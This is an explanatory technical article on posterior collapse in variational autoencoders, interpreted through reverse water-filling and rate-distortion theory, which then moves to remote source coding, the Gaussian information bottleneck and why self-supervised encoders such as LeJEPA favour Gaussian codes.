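A variational autoencoder (VAE) limits the precision of its code by adding Gaussian noise to it instead of rounding it, and its training objective penalises the information that the code carries. After training, some latents often carry no information. The encoder outputs the same noise distribution for them whatever the input, and they have no effect on the decoder's output. Researchers call this state *posterior collapse* and usually treat it as a failure. When the loss is squared error, much of the collapse is reverse water-filling, because encoding a component with little variance would increase the information penalty more than it would reduce the error. Deep networks can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the spectrum.

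### The objective as a price on bits

For each input x, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent and draws the code z from the Gaussian q(z | x) with those parameters. The decoder maps z to a reconstruction X̂. The model treats the data as X̂ plus Gaussian noise with variance η² in each coordinate, and η² is called the *decoder variance*. Training minimises

L = E|X − X̂|² / (2η²) + β · E KL( q(z | X) ‖ p(z) ),

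where KL is relative entropy in nats, p(z) is a standard Gaussian called the *prior*, and β is a weight that the user chooses. With β = 1, −L equals the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO) up to a constant. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. A model with a general weight is a *β-VAE*.

Multiplying by 2η² turns the objective into D + 2βη²·KL, where D is the usual distortion. The rate-distortion problem has the same form. Since its curve has slope −1/(2θ) at water level θ, the point on the curve with that level minimises D + 2θR. The two problems therefore match at

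θ = βη²,

as long as the KL term measures the rate. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, interpret the β-VAE objective in this way.

The KL term, which Yang and Mandt used for their upper bound, exceeds the mutual information I(X; Z) by the relative entropy of the average code distribution from the prior. Hence

KL ≥ I(X; Z) ≥ I(X; X̂) ≥ R(D).

No VAE, however deep, can bring D + 2θ·KL below the value that reverse water-filling gives for a Gaussian source. A linear VAE with enough latents reaches that value.

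### The best linear VAE

Rotate the source to its components and give each component its own latent. For a component Y with variance λ, the encoder sends z = aY plus noise of variance s, and the decoder outputs wz. The component's share of D + 2θ·KL is

λ(1 − wa)² + w²s + θ(a²λ + s − 1 − ln s).

For a fixed decoder weight w, setting the derivatives with respect to a and s to zero gives a = w/(w² + θ) and s = θ/(w² + θ). Substituting these values leaves a function of one variable, v = w² + θ:

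θ( λ/v + ln(v/θ) ), with v ≥ θ.

The minimum is at v = λ if λ exceeds θ, and at v = θ otherwise. For an active component, the optimum is therefore

- squared decoder weight w² = λ − θ
- code noise s = θ/λ
- KL = ½ ln(λ/θ) nats.

For every other component, both weights are zero and the code noise is 1, so the latent follows the prior whatever the input is.

This is the optimal test channel. The gain wa is 1 − θ/λ, and the output noise has variance w²s = θ(1 − θ/λ). The variance of the code, a²λ + s, is 1, so the average code matches the prior and the KL term equals the rate. Because the value is also the lower bound, mixing components in the code could not improve on it.

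With β = 0.5 and η² = 1, the water level in the running example is 0.5.

| Variance | Encoder weight | Code noise | Squared decoder weight | KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.468 | 0.125 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total error is 1.25 at 2 bits, the same as in reverse water-filling. The third latent has collapsed because its component's variance is below the water level. With β = 1 and η² = 1, the level rises to 1 and the second latent collapses too. At β = 4, all three collapse. A VAE with five latents would leave at least two unused at any setting, because the source has only three components.

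### Likelihood or penalty?

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, argue that latents go unused because of the probabilistic model itself and not, as traditionally thought, because the KL term pulls the encoder's output towards the prior. The loss derived above shows why. With β = 1, dividing it by 2θ gives ½(λ/v + ln v) plus a constant, which is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with variance v. With the optimal encoder, the linear VAE is therefore fitting a Gaussian model to the data by maximum likelihood. The model is *probabilistic PCA*, in which the data are a linear function of a few Gaussian variables plus equal noise in every direction.

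If η² is fixed at 1, this model gives every direction a variance of at least 1, so it already overestimates a component with variance 0.25. Any positive decoder weight would make the overestimate worse. Lucas and colleagues also prove that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. They therefore recommend learning the decoder variance. On 1,000 MNIST images, they fixed η² at its best value for 50 latents and used the best-fitting weights for larger numbers of latents. The likelihood improved at first but fell beyond about 200 latents.

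Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, show that for general β, latent i collapses once βη² reaches the threshold λ_i. They attribute collapse to a competition between reconstruction and the part of the KL term that penalises large code means. The part that concerns the code noise is not essential, since the threshold stays the same if the noise is held at the prior's variance. Changing the prior's variance or letting the noise depend on the input has no effect either. They also prove that the state with all weights at zero is either the global minimum or a saddle point, so training in this model cannot get trapped there when a better solution exists.

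With β = 1, the reduced loss is the likelihood, so the explanation that blames the loss and the one that blames the likelihood differ only in wording. For a fixed decoder variance η², only the product βη² affects the solution, so lowering β and lowering η² are equivalent remedies. The remaining disagreement is about whether learning η² is enough.

### What a learned decoder variance does

When training also adjusts η², the loss includes the term (n/2) ln η², where n is the number of coordinates. The best η² is then D/n, the average squared error per coordinate. The outcome depends on β and the number of latents.

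Suppose first that there are as many latents as components. With β = 1, every η² up to the smallest component variance gives the same loss, because any of these values lets the model match the covariance matrix exactly. In the running example, η² = 0.25 gives a 3-bit code and η² = 0.01 gives a code of about 10 bits, with the same likelihood. No informative component collapses, but the objective doesn't determine the rate. With β below 1, η² shrinks towards zero and the rate grows without limit. With β above 1, there is a single optimum. At β = 1.2, the optimum is η² = 0.417, which puts the water level at 0.5 again and switches off the third latent.

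Wang and Ziyin find that, with a learned variance, complete collapse occurs when β is at least the largest component variance divided by the average variance. In the example, this ratio is 4/1.75, or about 2.29. They conclude that an ordinary VAE, with β = 1, can still collapse completely. This is correct, but for a linear VAE it happens only if all component variances are equal. In that case, a decoder that outputs the mean and adds equal noise in every direction already fits the covariance perfectly, so a linear code cannot improve the fit.

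A shortage of latents has a larger effect. With k latents and β = 1, the learned η² and the water level both equal the mean of the n − k discarded variances. The result is a water-filling solution only if the discarded variances are all equal. Otherwise, at least one of them exceeds the water level and should have received bits. With one latent in the running example, the water level θ is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The component with variance 1 is above this level but has no latent. The code uses 1.34 bits to reach an error of 1.875, while reverse water-filling needs 1.30 bits for the same error.

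The waste is small here because the spectrum is short. Suppose instead a source has 1,000 components with variances 1/i², and the VAE has 10 latents. The water level is then about 0.0001, about 1/87 of the variance of the first discarded component. It is this low because maximum likelihood fits a single η² to all 990 discarded directions, most of which have almost no variance. As a result, the VAE describes its ten components far too precisely, using 45 bits where reverse water-filling reaches the same total error with 26.

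### Do deep networks collapse at the same threshold?

Wang and Ziyin tested their thresholds on MNIST with a nonlinear encoder and decoder, five latents and η² = 1. The five largest component variances of the images are 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57. Complete collapse occurred at a β of about 5. As β passed the successive thresholds, the generated digits became blurrier and less varied, until the model always produced the same image.

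More recent tests cover only complete collapse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, propose that any VAE with a Gaussian decoder collapses when βη² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 8-dimensional Gaussian data and on small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, and a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The KL term reached zero close to the predicted thresholds of 1, 23.78 and 22.15. They describe the change as a phase transition. In the linear theory, the KL term, ½ ln(λ₁/θ), falls continuously to zero at the threshold, where its slope jumps.

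Their proof analyses small changes around the collapsed state and assumes the data are Gaussian. That assumption is unnecessary below the threshold. The loss of a linear VAE depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, so below the threshold a linear VAE has a lower loss than the collapsed state on any source, as does any network that can reproduce it. Above the threshold, the collapsed state is a local optimum, but it may not be the global one if the data are not Gaussian. For example, if the source has a small, distant cluster, an ideal code may still use bits above the threshold.

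Partial collapse follows the theory less closely. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST and 500 latents on CelebA, a set of face photographs. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 nats for at least 99 per cent of inputs. With η² fixed during training, the share of collapsed MNIST latents rose from 0 at η² = 0.01 to 27 per cent at 1 and 90 per cent at 10, as the theory predicts. On CelebA, it fell from 33 per cent at 0.1 to 3 per cent at 1, which the theory does not predict. When they trained η² as well, the result depended on its starting value.

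| Starting η² | Final η², MNIST | Collapsed, MNIST | Final η², CelebA | Collapsed, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 74% | 0.096 | 53% |
| 1 | 1.18 | 48% | 0.088 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 29% | 0.086 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 23% | 0.091 | 6% |
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 27% | 0.104 | 0% |

The runs on each dataset ended with similar decoder variances, so in a linear VAE they would also have similar water levels and numbers of active latents. In the deep networks, however, the share of collapsed latents on CelebA ranged from 0 to 55 per cent. Lucas and colleagues suggest that local optima contribute to collapse in deep VAEs. Fewer collapsed latents did not mean a better fit, since the best average ELBO on both datasets came from runs that started at η² = 1 and ended with about half of their latents collapsed.

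### How training can cause collapse

*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) explains collapse through the forces on the code noise during training. Reconstruction pushes the standard deviation σ of a latent's noise down, while the KL term pushes it up towards 1. If the reconstruction force fades faster than the KL force as σ approaches 1, a latent close to collapse cannot recover.

The linear VAE shows how this relates to water-filling. Assume that the code matches the prior and that the decoder is the best one for that code. The squared decoder weight is then λ(1 − σ²), the reconstruction force is λσ(1 − σ²)/η², and the KL force is β(1 − σ²)/σ. The ratio of the reconstruction force to the KL force is λσ²/θ. Near collapse, where σ is close to 1, this ratio is about λ/θ, so the latent recovers if its component's variance λ is above the water level θ and collapses if it is below. The forces balance at σ²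 = θ/λ, the optimal code noise. In the linear VAE, both forces fade at the same rate as σ approaches 1. With a nonlinear decoder, the reconstruction force can fade faster, so even a latent for a high-variance component can stay collapsed. This could explain why the results for the networks in the table depended on their starting values.

Demisse's theory is less precise about when collapse happens. In the idealised analysis, a latent needs a force ratio of at least 1 to stay active, but on CIFAR-10 the threshold between active and collapsed latents was about 0.006.

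His remedy reduces the noise in the decoder's input from σ to σ^λ, where the exponent λ is at least 1, but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. This cut the number of collapsed latents from 16 to 1 on black-and-white MNIST images and from 13 to 0 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. However, the penalty is still calculated with the larger noise σ, so it no longer accounts for all the information the decoder can receive. More active latents under this objective are therefore not evidence of a better trade-off between rate and distortion.

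The water level can also rise during training. *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (2026) analyses this for VQ-VAEs, which replace the noisy code with the nearest entry in a finite codebook. The codebook fixes the rate, so the water level depends on the variances of the encoder's outputs. If the encoder increases the amplitude of one of k active components by 1 per cent, the level rises by 2/k per cent for all components. In the running example at 2 bits, doubling the amplitude of the first component raises its variance to 16 and the level from 0.5 to 1, so the second component's rate falls from half a bit to zero. A component that the network learns early can therefore prevent others from receiving any bits before their amplitudes have grown.

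A common remedy is *KL annealing*, which starts training with β near zero and raises it gradually. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, prove that for data with many dimensions, the training of a linear VAE follows a set of differential equations, and use them to study annealing. A suitable schedule speeds up learning, but above a threshold value of β, the latents collapse however long training continues. Lucas and colleagues likewise found that latents kept active by annealing typically collapsed again once β returned to 1. This is expected if collapse is a property of the optimum, because annealing can help a network reach the optimum but cannot change which components lie below the final water level.

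### Small datasets raise the apparent variance of noise

So far we have used the source's covariance matrix, but a network has access only to the covariance of its training set. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, study data with one meaningful direction and background noise. The signal adds variance ρ in that direction, and the noise has variance ν in every direction, so the largest component variance is ρ + ν. They use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and check the results against simulations in 5,000 dimensions.

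With unlimited data and η² = 1, a linear VAE with one latent attains the rate-distortion curve of a Gaussian variable with variance ρ + ν. The latent collapses when β reaches ρ + ν, and more data cannot prevent this. The decoder recovers the signal best when the water level β equals the background noise ν, because the squared decoder weight in the linear formulas, ρ + ν − β, then equals the true signal variance ρ.

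With less data, the VAE falls short of the ideal curve, especially at high rates. Chance correlations make some directions of pure noise look important. With two samples per dimension, noise of variance 1 produces a sample covariance matrix whose largest eigenvalue is about 2.9. A VAE with a low water level then uses its latent to describe noise. A somewhat higher level helps. Among the β values compared in the case that Ichikawa and Hukushima plot, 1.5 is best with between 1 and about 2.6 samples per dimension, and 1 is best with more. A β above 2 prevents learning at any sample size.

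Extra latents make a VAE fit more noise when β is too low. When the data have one meaningful direction and the VAE has two latents, setting β below the noise level puts the variance of the noise directions above the water level, so the second latent fits noise. The extra latent doesn't change the best β, but training takes much longer to converge.

Ichikawa and Hukushima looked for these effects in three-layer networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured the quality of generated images with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares image features extracted by a separate network. As β grew, the models eventually collapsed. The best β was higher for small training sets and approached the estimated noise level as the sets grew. These trends agree with the theory, but the theory does not predict the distances themselves.

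### Decoders that can do without the code

A decoder with independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate can reproduce correlations between coordinates only by using the latents. More powerful decoders don't have this limitation. For example, an *autoregressive* decoder generates an image pixel by pixel, predicting each pixel from the previous ones, so it can model the whole distribution of images without using the latents.

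Alemi and colleagues describe the consequences with a *rate-distortion plane*. One axis is the rate R, measured by the KL term. The other is a distortion D defined as the average of −ln p(x | z), the negative log-probability that the decoder gives the input. For data with entropy H, they show that

H − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R.

Every model therefore lies on or above the line R + D = H. At one end of the line, the code contains all the information in the data and the distortion is zero, while at the other end the rate is zero and the decoder models the data without using the code. All points on the line have the same ELBO, −(R + D), so if the network is flexible enough to reach the line, training with β = 1 does not favor an informative code over an empty one.

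The linear VAE with a learned variance is a Gaussian case of this. Its 3-bit and 10-bit codes for the running example have the same likelihood because each extra nat of rate lowers the distortion in this sense by one nat.

Alemi and colleagues showed that training can end at the empty code. They generated data from a hidden binary variable plus noise, so that the data carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable. A flexible VAE trained on the ELBO matched the data distribution almost perfectly, but its code had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. This happened in dozens of runs from different starting points. They then trained the same network to minimise D while holding R at 0.5 nats. It matched the data equally well, and its code separated the two hidden values. Tuning β would not have reliably produced this rate, because the line relating D to R is straight and a single β cannot select a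 point on it.

Demisse found a milder version of the same ambiguity with PixelCNN, an autoregressive decoder for images. Two models had nearly equal scores, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but differed by a factor of 6.2 in how much of the decoder's capacity went to the latent code. The water-filling threshold does not apply to such models. Their latents can go unused even when the data have high-variance components, because the decoder can get the same information from neighbouring pixels.

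### Measured curves

A training run gives a single point on the rate-distortion plane. *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues, 2020) measures a whole curve for a trained model, keeping its decoder and prior fixed and using squared error as the distortion. For each trade-off between rate and distortion, the best code distribution for an input is proportional to the prior times exp(−b · squared error), where b is the weight on squared error. Sampling methods estimate the rate and distortion of this distribution as b increases from zero. The result is, on average, an upper bound on the model's true curve. For a linear VAE trained on MNIST, the estimate closely matched the curve given by an exact formula.

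Researchers compared VAEs with generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose decoders learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. At medium and high rates, VAEs had lower errors than GANs with the same architecture. Increasing the number of latents in a VAE from 2 to 10 and then to 100 reduced the error at high rates but increased it at low rates. Larger GANs improved at high rates without getting worse at low ones.

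Some of the VAE's loss at low rates occurs even for a Gaussian source. At zero rate, a fixed decoder receives random codes and outputs random samples. In the running example, the decoder trained at θ = 0.5 produces outputs with total variance 4, so its error at zero rate is 5.25 + 4 = 9.25, compared with 5.25 for always outputting the mean. A decoder trained at θ = 0.125 uses all three latents, its outputs vary more, and its error is 10.125. Huang and colleagues attribute the low-rate loss in deep VAEs mainly to "holes", regions of the code space that are likely under the prior but decode to meaningless images. They also found that blurring a VAE's outputs lowered its error at very low rates, which fits the Gaussian calculation because blurred samples vary less.

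Replacing squared error on pixels with squared error on a trained network's features left these comparisons much the same, but that experiment changed the metric only after the VAE was trained. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, changed it during training and found that the latents changed too. Many current image VAEs combine pixel error with a *perceptual loss*, which compares network features, or an *adversarial loss*, which rewards outputs that a second network accepts as real.

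Strano and colleagues trained two VAE architectures on CelebA and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with five values of β. In every configuration they tested, the final KL term fell as they increased the share of the perceptual or adversarial loss. They also prove that the ideal rate cannot rise when a suitably scaled perceptual loss replaces pixel error. If the perceptual loss never exceeds a constant times the pixel error, any reconstruction that meets the pixel-error limit also meets that limit multiplied by the constant. But the constant can be very large, so the proof gives little information about the size of the effect.

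They then held the rate fixed and measured how unequal the noise variances were across latents. Pixel error produced a few precise latents and many noisy ones, while the perceptual and adversarial losses spread the precision more evenly. Water-filling predicts this kind of effect. If the loss multiplies the squared error of component i by a weight c_i, then c_iλ_i replaces λ_i in every formula, and the code noise of an active latent becomes θ/(c_iλ_i). In the running example, weights of 0.25, 1 and 4 would make all three components equally important, and a total rate of 2 bits would give each component two thirds of a bit. Strano and colleagues argue that perceptual losses even out the components in a similar way because they ignore many differences between pixels. They could not calculate the weights for a deep network, so the theory explains the direction of the change but not its size.

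## What if the representation only has to predict something else?

Squared error on the input makes variance the measure of importance. That is the wrong measure when the decoder never has to reproduce the input X and only has to predict another quantity, the *target* Y. (Y stood for the rotated source in earlier sections. From here on it is the target.)

Suppose the weather station sends its noon readings so that the receiver can forecast the evening readings of the same instruments. The three components have variances 4, 1 and 0.25 at both times of day. Each noon component is correlated only with its own evening counterpart, with squared correlations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and different days are independent. A Gaussian variable with squared correlation ρ² to its target contains ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) bits about it, so the noon components contain 0.08, 0.5 and 1.66 bits about the evening. The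 first component has three quarters of the variance but only 3 per cent of this information, while the last has 5 per cent of the variance and 74 per cent of the information. With 2 bits available, reverse water-filling leaves out the last component, and its code contains 0.27 of the 2.24 bits that the noon readings contain about the evening.

### Equal distortion, unequal usefulness

Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* that rate and distortion measure how much information a code contains, but not which information or in what form. Suppose a source has two independent components, each with variance 1, and the target depends only on the first. Spending 1 bit on either component gives the same rate and the same total error, 1.25, but a code that spends it on the second is useless for predicting the target.

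Suppose one image autoencoder stores the positions of objects in its code and leaves their appearance to the decoder, while another produces blurrier reconstructions but has a code that reveals more about what the objects are. The first is better for locating objects, and the second is better for classifying images, even if it has a lower rate and a higher distortion. The form of the code also matters, because researchers often train only a linear model on top of it, and a linear model cannot use information that the code stores nonlinearly.

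Tschannen and colleagues therefore propose usefulness as a third axis beside rate and distortion, and conclude that nobody can guarantee it without knowing the task in advance. But if we know the task, we can measure distortion on the target and keep the rest of the theory.

### Squared error on the target

The simplest approach is to keep squared error but measure it on Y. Information theorists call this problem *remote source coding*, because the encoder can't directly observe the quantity that the decoder must reproduce. Gkagkos, Stylianou and Charalambous (2021), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Test Channels*, trace it to Dobrushin and Tsybakov (1962).

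Let M = E(Y | X) be the best estimate of the target from the input, and let Ŷ be the decoder's output. The difference Y − M is uncorrelated with every function of X, and Ŷ depends on Y only through X. The error therefore splits into two parts:

E|Y − Ŷ|² = E|Y − M|² + E|M − Ŷ|².

No code can reduce the first part. The second is the ordinary distortion of the estimate M, treated as a source, so the best encoder computes M and then compresses it. This holds for any distribution. In the Gaussian case, M is the linear function Σ_yx Σ_x⁻¹ X with covariance matrix Σ_yx Σ_x⁻¹ Σ_xy, and reverse water-filling applies to the eigenvalues of that matrix. The rate grows without limit as the total error approaches the unavoidable part.

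Gkagkos and colleagues prove a more general version in which the decoder also has its own measurement. The solution is again a form of water-filling, and the rate is the same whether or not the encoder has access to the decoder's measurement.

In the forecasting example, the variance of each component of M is ρ² times the evening variance, which gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.225. The middle component now comes first because it has the largest variance. The unavoidable error is 4.125, out of a total evening variance of 5.25.

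This solution no longer depends on the units of X, but it still depends on the units of Y. Halving the unit of the third evening reading would move that component from last place to first.

### The information bottleneck

A further change removes the units altogether by measuring prediction in bits. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, look for a code T, produced from X alone by a possibly random map, that minimises

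I(X; T) − β I(T; Y).

With weight β, one bit about the target is worth β bits about the input. A larger β leads to a longer code, the opposite of its effect in a β-VAE.

The *information bottleneck* is itself a rate-distortion problem. As the distortion between an input x and a code value t, take the relative entropy of the forecast p(y | x) from the forecast p(y | t). Its average is

E log( p(Y | X) / p(Y | T) ) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | X) = I(X; Y) − I(T; Y),

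which is the predictive information that the code loses. I(X; Y) is fixed by the data, so minimising the rate plus β times this distortion is the same as minimising the bottleneck objective. Tishby and colleagues did not choose this distortion measure in advance but derived it from the objective. According to *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020), minimising it is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

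*Comment on Deterministic Information Bottleneck* (2024) points out that classical rate-distortion theory fixes the distortion measure before anyone designs a code, whereas the distortion here uses p(y | t), which depends on the encoder. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) gives a remedy due to Harremoës and Tishby. The decoder outputs a probability distribution r over the target, and the distortion is the relative entropy of p(y | x) from r. This measure does not depend on the encoder. For any code, the best r is p(y | t), so the minimum is the same as before.

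As Dikshtein, Weinberger and Shamai (2022) note in *On Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Processes*, the bottleneck is formally another remote-source problem. The decoder outputs a probability forecast, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

A representation can need more bits about the input than it provides about the target. Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, gives an example with four equally likely inputs and a binary target. The target is 1 with probability 0.9 for two of the inputs and 0.1 for the other two. Recording which pair the input belongs to takes 1 bit and preserves everything the input reveals about the target, which is only 0.53 bits. Tschannen and colleagues describe an ideal code whose rate equals I(X; Y), but no such code exists when the target is noisy, as it is here.

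### The Gaussian solution

For jointly Gaussian X and Y, Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solve the problem exactly. The best code is a noisy linear function of the input,

T = AX + ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. They rely on an earlier proof by Globerson and Tishby that no other kind of code does better. The rows of A are multiples of the left eigenvectors v_i of the matrix

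Σ_{x|y} Σ_x⁻¹, with Σ_{x|y} = Σ_x − Σ_xy Σ_y⁻¹ Σ_yx.

Here Σ_{x|y} is the covariance that X still has once Y is known. Each eigenvalue, written u_i here, is between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of the variance of v_iᵀX that remains when Y is known, so 1 − u_i is the squared correlation ρ_i² between v_iᵀX and the best linear prediction of it from Y. (Chechik and colleagues write λ_i for this eigenvalue, but λ_i already stands for a component variance.)

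The solution for one direction takes only a few lines. Scale v_iᵀX to variance 1, multiply it by a, and add noise of variance 1. The code then has variance 1 + a². Its variance is 1 + ua² when Y is known and 1 when X is known, so in nats

I(X; T) = ½ ln(1 + a²) and I(T; Y) = ½ ln( (1 + a²) / (1 + ua²) ).

Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to a² to zero gives

a² = (β(1 − u) − 1) / u.

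This is positive only if β exceeds 1/(1 − u), or 1/ρ². At or below that threshold, the best choice is a = 0, and the code ignores the direction. Above it,

I(X; T) = ½ log₂( (β − 1)(1 − u)/u ) and I(T; Y) = ½ log₂( (β − 1)/(βu) ) bits.

For a single input whose squared correlation with the target is 0.5, u = 0.5 and I(X; Y) is half a bit. The threshold is β = 2. At β = 4, a² is 2, and the code contains 0.79 bits about the input and 0.29 bits about the target. At β = 10, it contains 1.58 bits about the input and 0.42 bits about the target. As the rate increases, the information about the target approaches half a bit but does not reach it at any finite rate.

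The threshold exists because even the first small fraction of a bit about X yields only ρ² times as much information about Y. If one bit about Y is worth fewer than 1/ρ² bits about X, the best code keeps no information about X. For any joint distribution, the data-processing inequality rules out a useful code when β is 1 or less. The Gaussian threshold is higher than 1 unless the correlation is perfect.

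### Directions switch on in order of correlation

*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) clarifies the role of variance by first rescaling the input to have equal variance in every direction. This rescaling does not change the mutual information. For a given amount of encoding noise, measuring any direction then takes the same number of bits, and directions differ only in how much they reveal about the target.

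The first bits therefore go to the direction with the highest correlation. The return on further bits falls as that direction is described more precisely, and a second direction starts to receive bits when the return has fallen to the second direction's ρ². In the forecasting example, the variance-0.25 component gets the first 1.58 bits. The variance-1 component starts to receive bits at β = 2, and the variance-4 component at β = 10, when the total rate is 4.75 bits. Reverse water-filling activates the same components in the opposite order.

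The rank of A jumps at each threshold, but A itself changes continuously because every new row starts at zero. Chechik and colleagues call these jumps in rank structural phase transitions. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes the result as a projection whose rank is controlled by β.

An older statistical method, *canonical correlation analysis*, finds the same directions by choosing the weighted sums of X and of Y that are most correlated. It relates to the bottleneck much as PCA relates to reverse water-filling. The user chooses the number of directions and usually weights each by its correlation. In the example at β = 4, those weights would be 0.95 and 0.71 for the two leading directions, a ratio of 1.3. The bottleneck's weights, for inputs of equal variance, have a ratio of 3.6, so it describes the more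 predictive direction far more precisely than the other.

### Water-filling on the signal-to-noise ratio

Dikshtein and colleagues write the Gaussian solution in a form that makes the comparison with reverse water-filling exact. Define the signal-to-noise ratio of direction i as γ_i = ρ_i²/(1 − ρ_i²), and set θ = 1/(β − 1). Then

- I(X; T) = Σ ½ log₂⁺(γ_i/θ)
- I(T; Y) = Σ ½ log₂⁺((1 + γ_i)/(1 + θ)).

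The reverse water-filling formula gives the rate, with γ_i replacing the variance λ_i. In the example, the ratios γ_i are 0.11, 1 and 9, and β = 4 sets the water level to one third. An ordinary squared-error encoder can reach the bottleneck optimum if a linear filter first rescales each direction to variance γ_i. The formulas extend to stationary processes as reverse water-filling does, with a ratio for each frequency.

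Ranking components by variance is correct when the target is the input plus independent noise of equal variance ν in every direction, because the components with the most variance then best predict the target. In this case γ_i = λ_i/ν, and the bottleneck code is exactly the reverse water-filling code for X at water level νθ.

Linear regression has a similar structure, with the noisy training outputs as the variable to compress and the unknown weights as the target. *Information bottleneck theory of high-dimensional regression* (2022) assumes equal noise on every output and equal prior variance for every weight. The bottleneck solution then depends on the data only through the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix of the regression inputs.

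When the noise differs between directions, the three criteria can lead to three different codes. The table compares them for the forecasting example at the same total rate, 3.17 bits, which corresponds to β = 4. The errors are those of the best decoder for each code.

| What the code is optimal for | Bits on variances 4, 1, 0.25 | Squared error on X | Squared error on Y | Bits about Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
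| Squared error on X | 2.06, 1.06, 0.06 | 0.69 | 4.47 | 0.47 |
| Squared error on Y | 1.14, 1.30, 0.73 | 1.08 | 4.37 | 1.06 |
| Information about Y | 0, 0.79, 2.38 | 4.34 | 4.70 | 1.75 |

The bottleneck code contains almost four times as much information about the evening as the code for reconstructing X, yet its forecasts have a larger squared error. Most of its bits go to a component whose evening variance is only 0.25, where a precise forecast adds many bits of information but removes little squared error. If the size of forecast errors in degrees is what matters, the code in the middle row is the right one. The bottleneck does not depend on units because it treats equal proportional gains in precision as equally valuable, which is wrong for some tasks.

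### Why would a self-supervised encoder produce Gaussian codes?

The information bottleneck needs a known target. *Self-supervised* learning does without labels and derives a target from the data, typically the code of another view of the same input, such as a different crop of a photograph. An encoder could satisfy this objective trivially by giving every input the same code. LeJEPA, a method that Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents this by pushing the distribution of codes towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Its regulariser, SIGReg, projects a batch of codes onto random directions and penalises any projection that does not look like a standard Gaussian. (Log-determinant objectives prevent the same collapse by rewarding codes that spread out.)

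Domb argues that the preference for Gaussian codes follows from the information bottleneck. The optimal bottleneck encoder is

p(t | x) ∝ p(t) exp( −β KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t) ) ),

so it depends on an input only through the forecast p(y | x), and two inputs with the same forecast get the same distribution of codes. If the target has K possible values, each forecast is a list of K probabilities that add up to 1. In self-supervised training, nobody knows which forecasts later tasks will need. Domb therefore assumes that the codes should favour no region of the set of such lists, and takes the uniform distribution over it, known as the flat Dirichlet distribution.

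A standard way to draw a uniformly random list of K probabilities is to divide each of K independent exponential variables by their sum. Each exponential variable is, with suitable scaling, the sum of the squares of two independent standard Gaussians. A code of 2K independent standard Gaussian numbers, the distribution that SIGReg aims for, can therefore generate the uniform distribution over forecasts.

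Squaring and adding each pair discards its angle, which has no predictive value in this construction. Domb puts the overhead from the angles at K ln 2π nats, or 26.5 bits for K = 10, and argues that it affects the rate but not the quality of prediction. However, ln 2π is only the differential entropy of a uniform angle. The number of bits the angles take depends on how precisely the input determines them. It is zero if they are pure noise and has no upper limit if the encoder sets them exactly.

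A more serious difficulty is that the bottleneck objective does not change when an invertible function transforms the code, which Domb acknowledges and calls gauge freedom. The objective therefore gives no reason to prefer a Gaussian code to any invertible transformation of it, and it leaves open the question of form that Tschannen and colleagues raised. The Gaussian shape comes from the assumption of uniform forecasts and a choice of coordinates. Exponential variables would produce the same forecasts with less overhead, but Domb prefers Gaussians because they are easier to optimise. The argument suggests that a Gaussian code is convenient and need not harm prediction, but it does not establish the abstract's claim that the preference is "a direct consequence" of the bottleneck.

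The uniform assumption also fits some tasks badly. When the input almost determines the label, as in most image classification, each forecast gives one class nearly all the probability, so the forecasts are far from uniformly distributed over all possible lists of probabilities.

In one of Domb's experiments, 20 equally likely inputs form 10 pairs, and the two inputs in a pair have the same forecast. The encoder's rate levelled off near ln 10 = 2.30 nats, below the 3.00 nats needed to identify the input, so it had learned to ignore the difference within each pair. The learned codes differed from the true forecasts but were equivalent to them for prediction, as gauge freedom allows.

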